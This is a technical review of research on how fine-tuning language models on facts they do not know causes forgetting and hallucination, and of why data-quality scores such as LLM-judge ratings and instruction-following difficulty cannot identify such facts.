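| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% | 8.5% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% | 12.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% | 17.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% |
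| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% | 14.8% |

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy. At the best epoch, it produced 69.9% accuracy on MaybeKnown questions, compared with 60.1% for training on HighlyKnown examples, and nearly the same accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. A model seems to need practice on facts it recalls unreliably in order to recall similar facts later, and to get little of this practice from questions it always answers correctly.

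This is a strong reason not to build a training set from only the best-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues found a related problem when they trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B only on HighlyKnown facts, which cut its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to 5%. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the natural mixture was Unknown, yet it did as well as the MaybeKnown set at the best epoch and fell behind only with longer training.

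Newer models show the same preference for the middle. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted EntityQuestions facts into five levels by how often the base model completed them correctly. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families for one epoch and averaged accuracy over test facts from all five levels, giving each level equal weight. Llama 3 8B, trained on 1,920 examples, scored as follows:

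| How often the base model completed the training facts correctly | Accuracy on the 10 training topics | Accuracy on 14 other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% | 46.2% |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | 57.5% | 53.7% |
| More than 75% | 53.9% | 50.3% |

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on facts the model had never answered correctly did noticeable harm after a single epoch. On the best-known test facts, the model trained on these facts scored 83.5%, compared with 93.2% for the model trained on the best-known facts. But new facts cannot fully explain the results, because the models did best with only 240 training examples, and more data tended to make them worse even when the facts in it were not new to them.

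### The harm spreads to other kinds of question

The seven relations that Gekhman and colleagues held back included who founded an organization and who wrote a book. Unknown examples lowered accuracy on these relations too, again mostly after the model had learned those examples. So a model that learned unfamiliar answers to "Where is this place located?" could become worse at naming a company's founder.

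The effect was smaller than on the training relations, with a maximum drop of about 6 points instead of 14. The linear formula for these questions was 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U, so both the benefit of Known examples and the harm of Unknown ones were less than half as large. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning a general habit of giving answers without a basis in its knowledge. Their accuracy figures are consistent with that, but also with damage to the model's stored facts.

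### True but unknown answers against false but familiar ones

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, compared true answers that a model did not know with false answers that it already gave. They used multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and four base models: Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They showed each model five solved examples, asked it a question, and kept the question only if the model put more than 50% of its confidence on one option. They then made three training sets of equal size for each model and field:

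| Training set | Questions | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonious | Those the model answered correctly | The true answers |
| Incompatible | Those the model answered wrongly | The true answers |
| Self-aligning | The same questions as in the incompatible set | The model's own wrong answers |

Each target answer included an explanation, and Ren and colleagues added an equal number of general instructions so that the training would resemble ordinary fine-tuning. After three epochs, both the harmonious and the self-aligning sets had produced better models on average than the incompatible set:

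| Test questions | Average gain from the harmonious set | Average gain from the self-aligning set |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training questions | 11.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Same field, from the MMLU benchmark | 14.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Other fields, from MMLU | 10.2 points | 7.0 points |

(Ren and colleagues' text puts the harmonious gain in other fields at 14.57 points, but the individual results they list average 10.2.)

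The most extreme case was Mistral 7B trained on history. It answered 67.7% of the MMLU history questions correctly after training on the harmonious set, 50.1% after the self-aligning set, whose answers were all false, and 29.4% after the incompatible set, whose answers were all true. Random guessing would score 25%.

The gain from the harmonious set is hard to interpret because questions that a model gets right are probably easier than those it gets wrong. Comparing the self-aligning and incompatible sets avoids this problem because they contain the same questions. However, the base model wrote the explanations for its own wrong answers, while the explanations for true answers came from GPT-3.5 or the original medical data set. Some of the self-aligning set's advantage may therefore come from wording already familiar to the model.

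A further experiment makes it more likely that knowledge matters too. Ren and colleagues kept the incompatible questions and their true answers but added the necessary facts to the training prompts. On test prompts without added facts, average accuracy rose by 8.2 points for Llama 2 7B, 9.5 for Llama 2 13B and 4.0 for Mistral 7B.

When Ren and colleagues mixed self-aligning and incompatible examples, training on some mixture usually worked better than training on the self-aligning examples alone, although the best proportion varied by model and field. As with the MaybeKnown result, the data that agreed most closely with the model did not work best. Ren and colleagues suggest that such data makes the model prefer some options too strongly over others. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, the fine-tuned versions that ranked the options most like their base model tended to score highest, but the relationship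 was not statistically significant in Llama 2 7B.

### Popular and obscure facts

Fine-tuning on facts that appeared in pre-training can still lead to lower accuracy if those facts were rare. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) pre-trained a small model on synthetic facts, some of which appeared far more often than others. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about either the most common or the rarest subjects. Training on the common subjects gave about 10% better accuracy on new questions, even though the model could recall every fact in its original format. The gap shrank with more pre-training, which suggests that it depends on how firmly the model has stored the facts.

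Researchers fine-tuned a language model on questions whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set asked about well-known subjects, such as which country Chrysler is in, and the other about obscure ones, such as the occupation of Edwin Wallock. Both sets had the same kinds of question and the same answers. The test questions had other answers, so repeating the training answers could not help. The model scored 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones.

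Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the usual architecture of language models. To answer a question about someone's occupation, it adds up evidence from the subject's name and from the type of question:

score of an answer = w × (evidence from the name) + (1 − w) × (evidence from the question type)

The weight w is the share of attention that goes to the name, and the remaining 1 − w goes to the question type. The question type alone favors common answers such as "actor". Suppose it gives "actor" a score of 1 and "geologist" a score of 0, while a geologist's name gives "geologist" 2 and "actor" 0. The correct answer scores higher when 2w is greater than 1 − w, which means w is above one third. If the fact is weakly stored and the name gives "geologist" only 0.5, w has to be above two thirds.

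When the model trains on a weakly stored fact, the question type may predict the target better than the name does. If so, training lowers w, and because questions of the same type share this adjustment, other names lose influence too. Answers that rely on weakly stored facts are the first to change to "actor", although the facts are still in the parameters. In the experiment, the real model paid less attention to the subject after training on obscure facts, and most of the harm from this training was on less popular test questions.

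Ghosal and colleagues used larger question sets and Llama and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters. Training on the better-known half of the data beat training on the lesser-known half by 4 points on EntityQuestions, 6 on PopQA (a similar collection) and 7 on history questions from MMLU. They chose the learning rate and stopping point separately for each training set, so early stopping did not remove the difference. Training on a random half worked only slightly worse than training on the better-known half, much as known facts of the same type protected the models in Dang and colleagues' experiment.

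Gekhman and colleagues found that the best-known facts were not ideal for fine-tuning, while Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the better-known half. These results probably don't conflict, because HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts together made up 47% of the questions in Gekhman and colleagues' data, so the better-known half of a similar collection would contain many of both. This comparison is rough because Ghosal and colleagues sorted facts by the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page, or by the model's loss, and never tested whether the model could produce them.

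### From lower accuracy to hallucination

Most of these experiments measure accuracy and use it to draw conclusions about hallucination. For facts that a model has lost, this is reasonable. In the half-Unknown experiment, the fine-tuned PaLM 2-S answered every test question, so each correct answer that it lost became a wrong answer and not a refusal. (Gekhman and colleagues recorded this for comparison with a version that learned to say "I don't know" to Unknown questions, which largely avoided the late decline.)

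Accuracy does not show whether a model guesses more often on questions it never knew the answers to. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) is useful here because it started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned and sometimes declined to answer. The researchers used LoRA to teach it between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. In almost all runs, more facts moved to a lower category of knowledge than to a higher one. The model also became more confident and rarely declined to answer. When a few entities dominated the training answers, it tended to repeat them. This looks like the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described.

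Each short answer contained a single fact, so researchers could label each training example as Known or Unknown. A paragraph can contain both known and unknown facts, and Gekhman and colleagues caution that removing Unknown examples still needs testing on longer text.

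## Whether the errors come from learned guessing or damaged memory

The experiments on short answers did not show whether training on unknown facts teaches a student to guess, as Gekhman and colleagues believe, or damages its memory of facts it already knows. Later experiments help distinguish these explanations.

### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compare three accounts of the forgetting and work out where each would lead us to expect harm.

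The first explanation is learned guessing. Schulman argues that training a model to give answers it does not know teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. If this is the cause, harm should appear whenever the training set contains facts the model does not know, whatever their subject.

The second is limited storage. A model's parameters can hold only so much, so a nearly full model has to lose old facts to store new ones. The losses should then be spread widely over all its stored facts and grow with the number of new ones.

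The third possible explanation is interference. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so a training step that changes its answer for one name also changes its answers for names like it. If interference causes the errors, training should mainly damage the model's memory of facts that resemble the new ones, and new facts about something unlike anything the model knows should do little harm.

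All three explanations could be true at once, but they predict that different kinds of new facts will be harmful, and an experimenter can test this by varying the new facts in the fine-tuning data.

### The decline in a smaller model

Kaplan and colleagues first recreated the PaLM 2-S experiment with Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They kept four relations (a place's country, a country's capital, a work's language and a work's country of origin) and trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. They tested it on other HighlyKnown facts from the same relations.

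Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. A model trained only on the Known facts finished at 95.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B showed the same pattern and ended at 85% or 86%, compared with 95% to 97% after training on Known facts alone.

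This result confirms that learning new facts causes the late decline, but any of the three explanations could account for it.

### Invented places and random identifiers

To distinguish between the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned each one a real country at random. Every fact answered the same question, "Which country is X located in?" Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The training sets ranged from a thousand facts to a million.

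The model learned every new fact in every run, and it still answered at least 90% of the Known training questions correctly. Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places outside the training set by 39 points from its peak, while random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The drops were almost the same when the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels, at about 40 points for a million name-like places and about 4 for a million identifiers.

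They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with tokens from the identifiers, and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities in the base model | Loss of accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
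| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity is the average cosine between the model's internal representations of the invented names and of real cities, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. Kaplan and colleagues measured it before fine-tuning, so the training did not create the ordering.

This is good evidence for interference, because the harm grows steadily with the similarity while the number of facts, the question and the training method stay the same.

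This is also evidence against limited storage as the cause of the errors, but only for a model with spare capacity. Picking one of roughly 200 countries takes less than 8 bits of information, so a million such answers take less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence doesn't show how a model close to its storage limit would behave.

The case against learned answering is weaker than Kaplan and colleagues suggest. They argue that a habit of answering should do the same damage whatever the names look like, since the model gets equal practice at producing unknown answers. But a habit can be limited to certain kinds of question. Kang and colleagues found that models carried over their guesses from unfamiliar training questions to unfamiliar test questions, but mostly not to familiar ones. A model trained on random identifiers might likewise learn to guess a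 country for similar strings and still answer normally about Milan. The more the new names resembled real ones, the more the habit would spread to real names, which would produce the same ordering as in the table.

The test questions favor the interference explanation. They were all HighlyKnown, so the base model already had a good answer available. Practice at guessing seems unlikely to displace such an answer unless something had also weakened the fact or the model's access to it.

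### How Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model that links keys to answers. Each subject's key is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Given a key, the memory scores every possible answer and returns the one with the highest score. Similar subjects have overlapping keys, so looking up Milan also retrieves some of what is stored for similar names.

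Now suppose the model trains on "Bergadena is in Greece". The step raises Greece's score for Bergadena, and it also changes Greece's score for Milan:

change in Greece's score for Milan = η × a × ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and a measures how strongly the step favors Greece over the answers the model currently predicts. The last term is the overlap between the two keys, calculated by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. For keys of length 1, the overlap is close to 1 if they are nearly identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

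Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say Milan's score is 5.0 for Italy and 3.0 for Greece, and each new Greek place adds 1.0 to Greece's score for that place. If the new names overlap with Milan by 0.7, each one adds 0.7 to Greece's score for Milan, and after three of them Greece leads with 5.1. Names that overlap by only 0.05 would raise the score to 3.15. (The example ignores the smaller changes in Italy's score.)

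In the experiment the countries were random, so the pushes went in many directions and partly canceled out. According to the model, the remaining disturbance grows with the square root of the number of new facts and in proportion to their typical overlap with the old fact. The old fact is lost when the disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead. Weakly held facts should therefore be lost first, and they were in the replication. Accuracy fell about 21 points from its level before fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 13 on HighlyKnown facts.

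The derivation simplifies a good deal by assuming that each new fact has a different answer, although the countries used as answers repeated, and that the keys stay fixed during training. Kaplan and colleagues measured the keys and found that they moved. The representations of known places drifted by about 5% in the first epoch, whether the model was learning random identifiers or name-like places. The drift then stopped with random identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like places. This fits the general idea of interference but not the assumption of fixed keys.

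The account also gets some comparisons wrong if we take the measured similarities at face value. It predicts a disturbance proportional to the square root of the number of new facts multiplied by their similarity, which gives 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 for a million identifiers and 100 × 0.71 = 71 for 10,000 name-like places. Yet the identifiers caused a drop of about 4 points and the name-like places a drop of 10.3. Much of the 0.45 may be a component that all the language model's representations share and that doesn't affect which answer it gives. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it is best used to judge which of two equally large sets of new facts is more dangerous.

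### Whether the model stops attending to the name

Dang and colleagues looked for the damage in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words when it predicts the next one. They used the invented people described in the previous section. These are the test accuracies behind the drop of more than half that followed when one type of fact was entirely new:

| Type of fact made unknown | Accuracy on that type, all training facts known | Accuracy on that type, its training facts unknown | Accuracy on real questions (19.9% with all training facts known) |
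|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Larger models did no better. After gentler training for a single epoch, Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% of its accuracy on the affected type, relative to a version trained on known facts. The storage explanation does not easily account for this, since a model with about twenty times as many parameters should have had more storage capacity.

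Dang and colleagues then measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name as it produced the first token of the fact. Attention to the name fell as the share of unknown facts rose. Both attention and accuracy fell faster when the training set contained no known facts of the affected type, the condition that did the most harm in their earlier comparisons. This resembles the theory of Ghosal and colleagues, in which a model that attends too little to the name gives an answer typical of the question, although the fact is still stored in its parameters.

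Since this correlation could arise in several ways, Dang and colleagues also intervened by adding a penalty to the loss that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to what they had been before fine-tuning. This substantially reduced the errors on the affected type and on real questions. But on the real questions, attention to the name fell even further than it had without the penalty, so accuracy does not simply follow the amount of attention on the name.

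It is also unclear how much of the loss is forgetting. The baseline model had practiced answering questions about topics such as majors using facts it knew, and the comparison model had not, so part of the gap may come from this missing practice. Gekhman and colleagues tested for this possibility in their experiment by deleting their Unknown examples. The timing of the loss raises the same doubt. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the affected type was already down by 52% after one epoch and by about as much after 20, although the model had learned only about half of the unknown training facts after three epochs and over 95% after 20. If storing new facts caused the damage, we would expect it to grow as the model stored more of them, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' replication.

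### Damage to the stored facts themselves

The synthetic experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* suggest that the errors do not come from attention. The researchers trained a small transformer, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, though some knowledge survived. The collapse was worse with more new people.

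The sudden collapse seems to have depended on the people being unfamiliar to the model. In a related run, the researchers fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its pre-training data. No such collapse followed, and accuracy on these people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The researchers first suspected that fine-tuning on new people had disrupted the model's attention, but its attention patterns hardly changed. They then built a much simpler network with a single hidden layer and no attention, taught it 8,192 random pairs of keys and answers, and trained it on new pairs. It lost the old pairs in much the same way. They concluded that the damage was mostly in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that seem to store most of its facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results agree, since training only those layers caused almost exactly as much forgetting as training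 the whole model.

The keys in the simple network were random and not designed to resemble each other, but each was a list of only 64 numbers, so some of the thousands of keys had to overlap. Limited storage and interference are therefore hard to tell apart in a crowded memory, because the lack of room causes the overlap. Random identifiers may have been harmless in Qwen partly because its representations are much longer.

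The disagreement about attention may come from the format of the training data. The small transformer was trained on biographies in both pre-training and fine-tuning, so it had no new format to learn. Dang and colleagues' model had to learn to answer questions. So did the simplified transformer in Ghosal and colleagues' theory, where the harmful shift in attention arises while the model learns to respond to a question that was absent from pre-training. If this is right, unknown facts can both overwrite stored associations and teach the model a poor way of retrieving facts it still stores. The retrieval problem should be easier to repair, and Dang and colleagues found that a small amount of late training on known facts restored much of the accuracy, even for types of fact not included in that training.

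### What the forgetting experiments leave out

Kaplan and colleagues test only questions that the model used to answer correctly, so their results are about forgetting. They conclude that interference is a main cause of the errors, and the evidence supports this for forgotten facts. Their results provide little evidence about guessing on questions the model could never answer.

*How do language models learn facts?* bears more directly on guessing, because its researchers also tested the model during pre-training on 16,000 people who were not in the data. The model first learned how common each birthplace, employer and so on was, then made no visible progress for a while, and finally began to learn which facts belonged to which person. Until this last phase, its predictions for people outside the data matched the overall frequencies, like the student in the painter example that gives each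 town 25%. Once it started recalling facts about people in the data, it also started giving too much probability to wrong answers about people outside it, though it was still less confident about them than about people in the data.

A model can become overconfident about unknown people before any fine-tuning, and without learning from a writer who knows more than it does. An associative memory would behave this way because it returns the highest-scoring answer for any key, even the name of a painter it has never stored. The score comes from the stored names that resemble hers.

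Learned answering therefore has a narrower but still important role. The model's memory produces a candidate answer whether or not the model knows the fact, and fine-tuning influences whether the model states that answer or says "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' experiments are the better evidence for this, since changing only the targets or rewards on unfamiliar questions changed how often the model abstained. A training method that prevented all interference could still produce a model that names a town when asked about a painter it doesn't know.

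Gekhman and colleagues largely prevented the late decline by replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". This result fits both explanations, because the change removed both the practice at guessing and the new facts that could have interfered with the old ones.

### Questions of a kind the model never trained on

The strongest support for learned guessing in Gekhman and colleagues' work was that the harm spread to seven relations that were absent from training. Interference could also explain this spread in at least two ways.

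The first route is through similar subjects. The test questions were about different people and things from the training questions, but some were similar. For example, some training questions asked where an organization was founded, and questions for one held-out relation asked who founded an organization. If the model stores facts about similar organizations in overlapping ways, learning where one was founded could disturb what it knows about who founded another.

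The second route is through similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained the model on a reasoning task that used unknown facts about their invented people, such as answering "Who died first?" when given two names, and then tested it on variants of the task. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.6% on variants that kept most of the words but changed the meaning ("Who died later?"). It fell by 6.7% on variants that kept the meaning but changed the words ("Identify which individual died at an earlier date"), hardly more than the 5.9% on tasks that differed in both. The questions in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment are all short and built from templates, and some share their main verb, such as "Where was X founded?" and "Who founded X?"

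Interference would also explain why the harm was less than half as large on the held-out relations, whose questions have less in common with the training questions. But a learned habit of guessing could also be weaker on questions that are less like the training questions.

Some evidence counts against the first route. The people Dang and colleagues invented all had names from the same two lists of first names and surnames, so if similar names were enough to spread the damage, training on unknown majors should have harmed the model's recall of birth years. Accuracy on birth years fell only from 54.9% to 53.9%, while accuracy on real questions about quite different subjects fell from 19.9% to 16.5%. The comparison is unfair, though, because the training set still included known birth years, which probably protected that type of fact.

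Kaplan and colleagues' experiments cannot settle the matter, because their held-out questions all came from relations in the training set. Their memory model also gives each subject a single answer, so it would need to be extended to describe someone with both a birthplace and a spouse. Interference is therefore a plausible explanation for the spread to new relations, so the spread alone is no longer good evidence for learned guessing.

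Random identifiers could provide a better test. A researcher could teach a model the locations of thousands of places with names like Loc_fcfb46ee, then ask it who founded real companies, wording the questions quite differently from the training examples. Similar names or wording could not easily explain a large drop in accuracy. If the base model had learned to abstain sometimes, the researcher could also include companies whose founders it never knew and count how often it now named a founder anyway.

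## Why a quality score cannot tell whether the student knows the answer

Whichever mechanism does the damage, a developer who wants to avoid it has to find the training examples that contain facts the student does not know. Quality scores cannot identify these examples, although many training sets already include such scores and a language model can add them cheaply. A high score does not mean that the student knew the answer, even if it comes from a better scorer.

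### How developers score answers

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of filtering training data by a quality score. Chen and colleagues started with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They gave ChatGPT each instruction and its answer and asked it to rate the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5, then explain the rating. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. When GPT-4 compared answers, LLaMA models trained on this 18% of the data did better than models trained on all of it. Human judges also preferred the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data, choosing its answer on 63 of 160 prompts and the answer of the model trained on all the data on 33.

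Later scorers use other rubrics. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that asks for ratings of rarity, complexity and informativeness from 1 to 10, plus an overall rating. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rubric with GPT-4o-mini on about 300,000 examples. It converts the overall rating to a scale from 0 to 5, adjusts some scores by comparing similar examples, and counts 3 or more as high, which corresponds to an overall rating of at least 7 out of 10.

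*LuxIT* (2025) describes a training set in Luxembourgish, and *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method for turning pre-training text into questions and answers.

| Source | Judge | What the judge rates | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT | Accuracy | 4.5 out of 5 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Rarity, complexity, informativeness, overall quality | 3 out of 5 overall |
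| *LuxIT* | GPT-5-mini | Language, factual accuracy, following the instruction, helpfulness | 2 out of 3 on each |
| *FineInstructions* | Flow Judge, a model with 3.8 billion parameters | Whether the answer addresses the query without padding | 4 out of 5 |

The judge's own knowledge affects these scores. In one example from Pang and colleagues, the question was which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024, and the training answer was that he had not been shot. GPT-4 gave this answer 5, the top score, and a human gave it 1. Presumably GPT-4 had not learned about the shooting.

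The student's knowledge does not affect the scores. Chen and colleagues trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on the same 9,229 examples, and Yang and colleagues used one set of scores for base models from three developers.

### One score for students who know different things

Let s(x, y) be the score of a prompt x and its answer y, and suppose the developer keeps every example that scores at least τ. For a given student, the right decision is to keep the example if the student knows every fact in the answer and to set it aside otherwise. (Setting it aside could mean removing it or rewriting it.)

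For the question about Toledo District, the right decision is to keep the example for Student A and set it aside for Student B. But s(x, y) is the same for both students, so whatever τ is, the developer either keeps the example for both, which is wrong for Student B, or sets it aside for both, which is wrong for Student A.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of mistakes for a whole training set. Let D be the share of examples that one student knows and the other does not. Each of these examples produces exactly one wrong decision, so the two students' error rates must satisfy

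error rate for A + error rate for B ≥ D

At least one student therefore has an error rate of D/2 or more. For example, Roberts and colleagues' two T5 models scored 21 points apart on TriviaQA. If we count a correct answer as knowledge, the models differ on at least 21% of the questions, so any score that ignores the student would be wrong about one of them on at least 10.5% of the questions.

The proof makes no assumption about the judge, so it applies to a panel of experts and to a perfect fact-checker.

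A quality score can still be useful on average. Language models tend to know the same famous facts, so a score that favored famous facts would raise the share of known examples for most students. Ghosal and colleagues got better results from facts about popular subjects. A score for accuracy may also help a little. A student is less likely to have learned a false claim than a true one, unless the false claim is a common misconception, so removing false answers should also remove some unknown ones. Whether a particular quality score raises or lowers the share of known examples depends on its rubric.

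### Weighting the loss by quality

A developer can also keep every example and multiply its loss by a weight that rises with the score. The upward push on a target token, which was proportional to one minus its probability p, is then proportional to

w × (1 − p)

where w is the weight. Suppose the weight is the score divided by 3, and Student B trains on two examples. One is the paragraph about Toledo District, with a score of 5. The other is a blunt one-line answer that Student B already knows, with a score of 2:

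| Student B's training example | Score | Probability of the word that requires the fact | Push without weights | Push with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer, unknown fact | 5 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1.66 |
| Blunt answer, known fact | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With the weights, training pushes the model about twelve times as strongly toward the unknown fact as toward the known one, up from five times without them. The weight multiplies the loss on every token of the answer, so the developer cannot train the model more strongly to write a good paragraph without also training it more strongly to say "Punta Gorda".

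Filtering is weighting with every weight set to 0 or 1. It can strengthen the push in another way if the developer uses the time saved for extra passes through the smaller set. Chen and colleagues kept the number of passes the same, but extra passes would give the student more chances to learn the remaining unknown facts, which do most of their harm when the student learns them.

### Rubrics that reward depth

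A good answer to a specialist question often contains specialist facts. LIMA is a set of about 1,000 examples that researchers selected by hand for quality. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) noticed that one LIMA answer cites "Klämbt, 2009" for the claim that glial cells migrate in the brain. A human reader would reasonably rate the answer higher for having a source. But a base model has probably seen this reference too rarely to have learned it, so the example may instead teach the student to finish a biological claim with a plausible surname and year.

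Pang and colleagues' rubric rewards such material directly, since rarity is one of the three properties the judge rates. Their method then favors rarity again by choosing, among examples with the same score, those least like the rest of the collection first. Variety is a sensible goal for a training set, but an example may be unusual either because of its format or because it is about something obscure.

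Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four simple measures of quality. For each measure, they sorted the training examples by score, divided them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The most reliable sign of useful data was an answer that was long relative to its prompt. Another measure that often looked promising is higher when the answer contains rarer words. They judged usefulness by how well the models predicted held-out answers and by another model's ratings of the models' responses, but did not test factual accuracy separately.

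A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it is more likely to include something the student does not know. Suppose the student had a 79.4% chance of knowing each claim, the share known in Becker and colleagues' test, and that these chances were independent. It would then know every claim in half of all answers with three claims, but in only 6% of answers with twelve. The decline should be slower for real answers because their claims are not independent: a student that knows one fact about a painter is more likely to know the next.

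All this makes it plausible that rubrics for depth give higher scores to answers containing facts the student doesn't know, but none of these studies measured whether they do. A direct test would be to score a large set of answers, find out which of their claims a particular student knows, and check whether answers with more unknown claims score higher.

### Instruction-following difficulty

One popular quality score does depend on the student. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, which measures how much the question helps the model predict the answer:

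IFD = (average loss on the answer, given the question) / (average loss on the answer alone)

They first fine-tuned the student for one pass on about 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions, then used it to calculate the IFD of each example in the training set. They discarded examples with an IFD above 1, because such a value means that the question made the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two do not belong together. From the rest they selected the examples with the highest IFD. A LLaMA model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the original Alpaca model in comparisons judged by GPT-4, and a model trained on examples with low IFD did worst of all the versions they tried.

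Li and colleagues argue that current models learn most of their knowledge in pre-training, so any remaining difficulty should come from following the instruction. That assumption fails for an answer the student does not know. Take the losses for "Punta Gorda" from the first section, and suppose that without the question both students give "Punta" a probability of 0.0001 and "Gorda" after it 0.60. (Total losses give the same ratio as averages here, since the answer is the same length in both cases.)

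| | Loss with the question | Loss without the question | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A, which knows the fact | 0.27 | 9.72 | 0.03 |
| Student B, which does not | 6.73 | 9.72 | 0.69 |

Both values are below 1, so neither student's developer would discard the example. But Student B's developer is far more likely to select it, because the selection rule favors high values. IFD reflects the difference in knowledge, but the rule wrongly favors the example for the student who doesn't know the answer.

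Reversing the rule would not make IFD a test of knowledge. In a 200-word answer, the loss on one unfamiliar name has little effect on the average, and most of the loss comes from the choice of words. A request for a poem can have a high IFD because it does little to narrow down which poem to expect.

In practice, the score may not involve the student either. According to Li and colleagues, later work found that weak and strong models give consistent IFD scores, so small models can be used for filtering. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, a 2025 study of how data quality affects training, used a small GPT-2 model for this reason. If GPT-2 ranks examples much as a far larger model does, the ranking must mostly reflect the text, since the two models know very different amounts. Once the scoring model is fixed, IFD depends only on the prompt and answer, so the argument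 about Students A and B applies in full.

The cut-off at 1 is useful for a different purpose, removing examples whose solution probably doesn't match the instruction. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for writing code in the hardware language Verilog, discards every example with an IFD of 1 or more for this reason.

### Truthfulness and helpfulness in Llama 3.1 8B

Wu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on answers written to be helpful makes a model less truthful. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on different amounts of LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers full of specialist knowledge. They asked each model for 500 biographies and measured truthfulness with FActScore. To measure helpfulness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained only on LIMA, without considering whether either was correct. Ties counted as half a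 win, so the LIMA model scores 50 by definition.

The researchers ran the experiment with LFRQA alone and with LIMA added:

| Share of LFRQA in training | Truthfulness, LFRQA alone | Helpfulness, LFRQA alone | Truthfulness, with LIMA | Helpfulness, with LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 44.4 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 56.5 | 22.1 | 51.0 | 34.7 |
| 40% | 53.4 | 15.6 | 47.5 | 29.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 16.8 | 44.3 | 30.1 |
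| 100% | 50.2 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 26.3 |

With LFRQA alone, truthfulness fell from 56.5 to 50.2 as the share of the collection rose from 10% to 100%. It also fell from 82.2 to 73.8 on descriptions of 500 people and things without a Wikipedia page. Adding LIMA raised helpfulness on the biographies by 11 to 14 points but lowered truthfulness by 3 to 6 points.

Using more of the collection also means training on more examples, which could do harm by itself. Wu and colleagues therefore made a second version of LFRQA, removing the quarter of claims that the base model was least certain of (by a measure called claim-conditioned probability). With this version, truthfulness rose as the amount of data grew, but the models were less helpful than those trained on the original answers.

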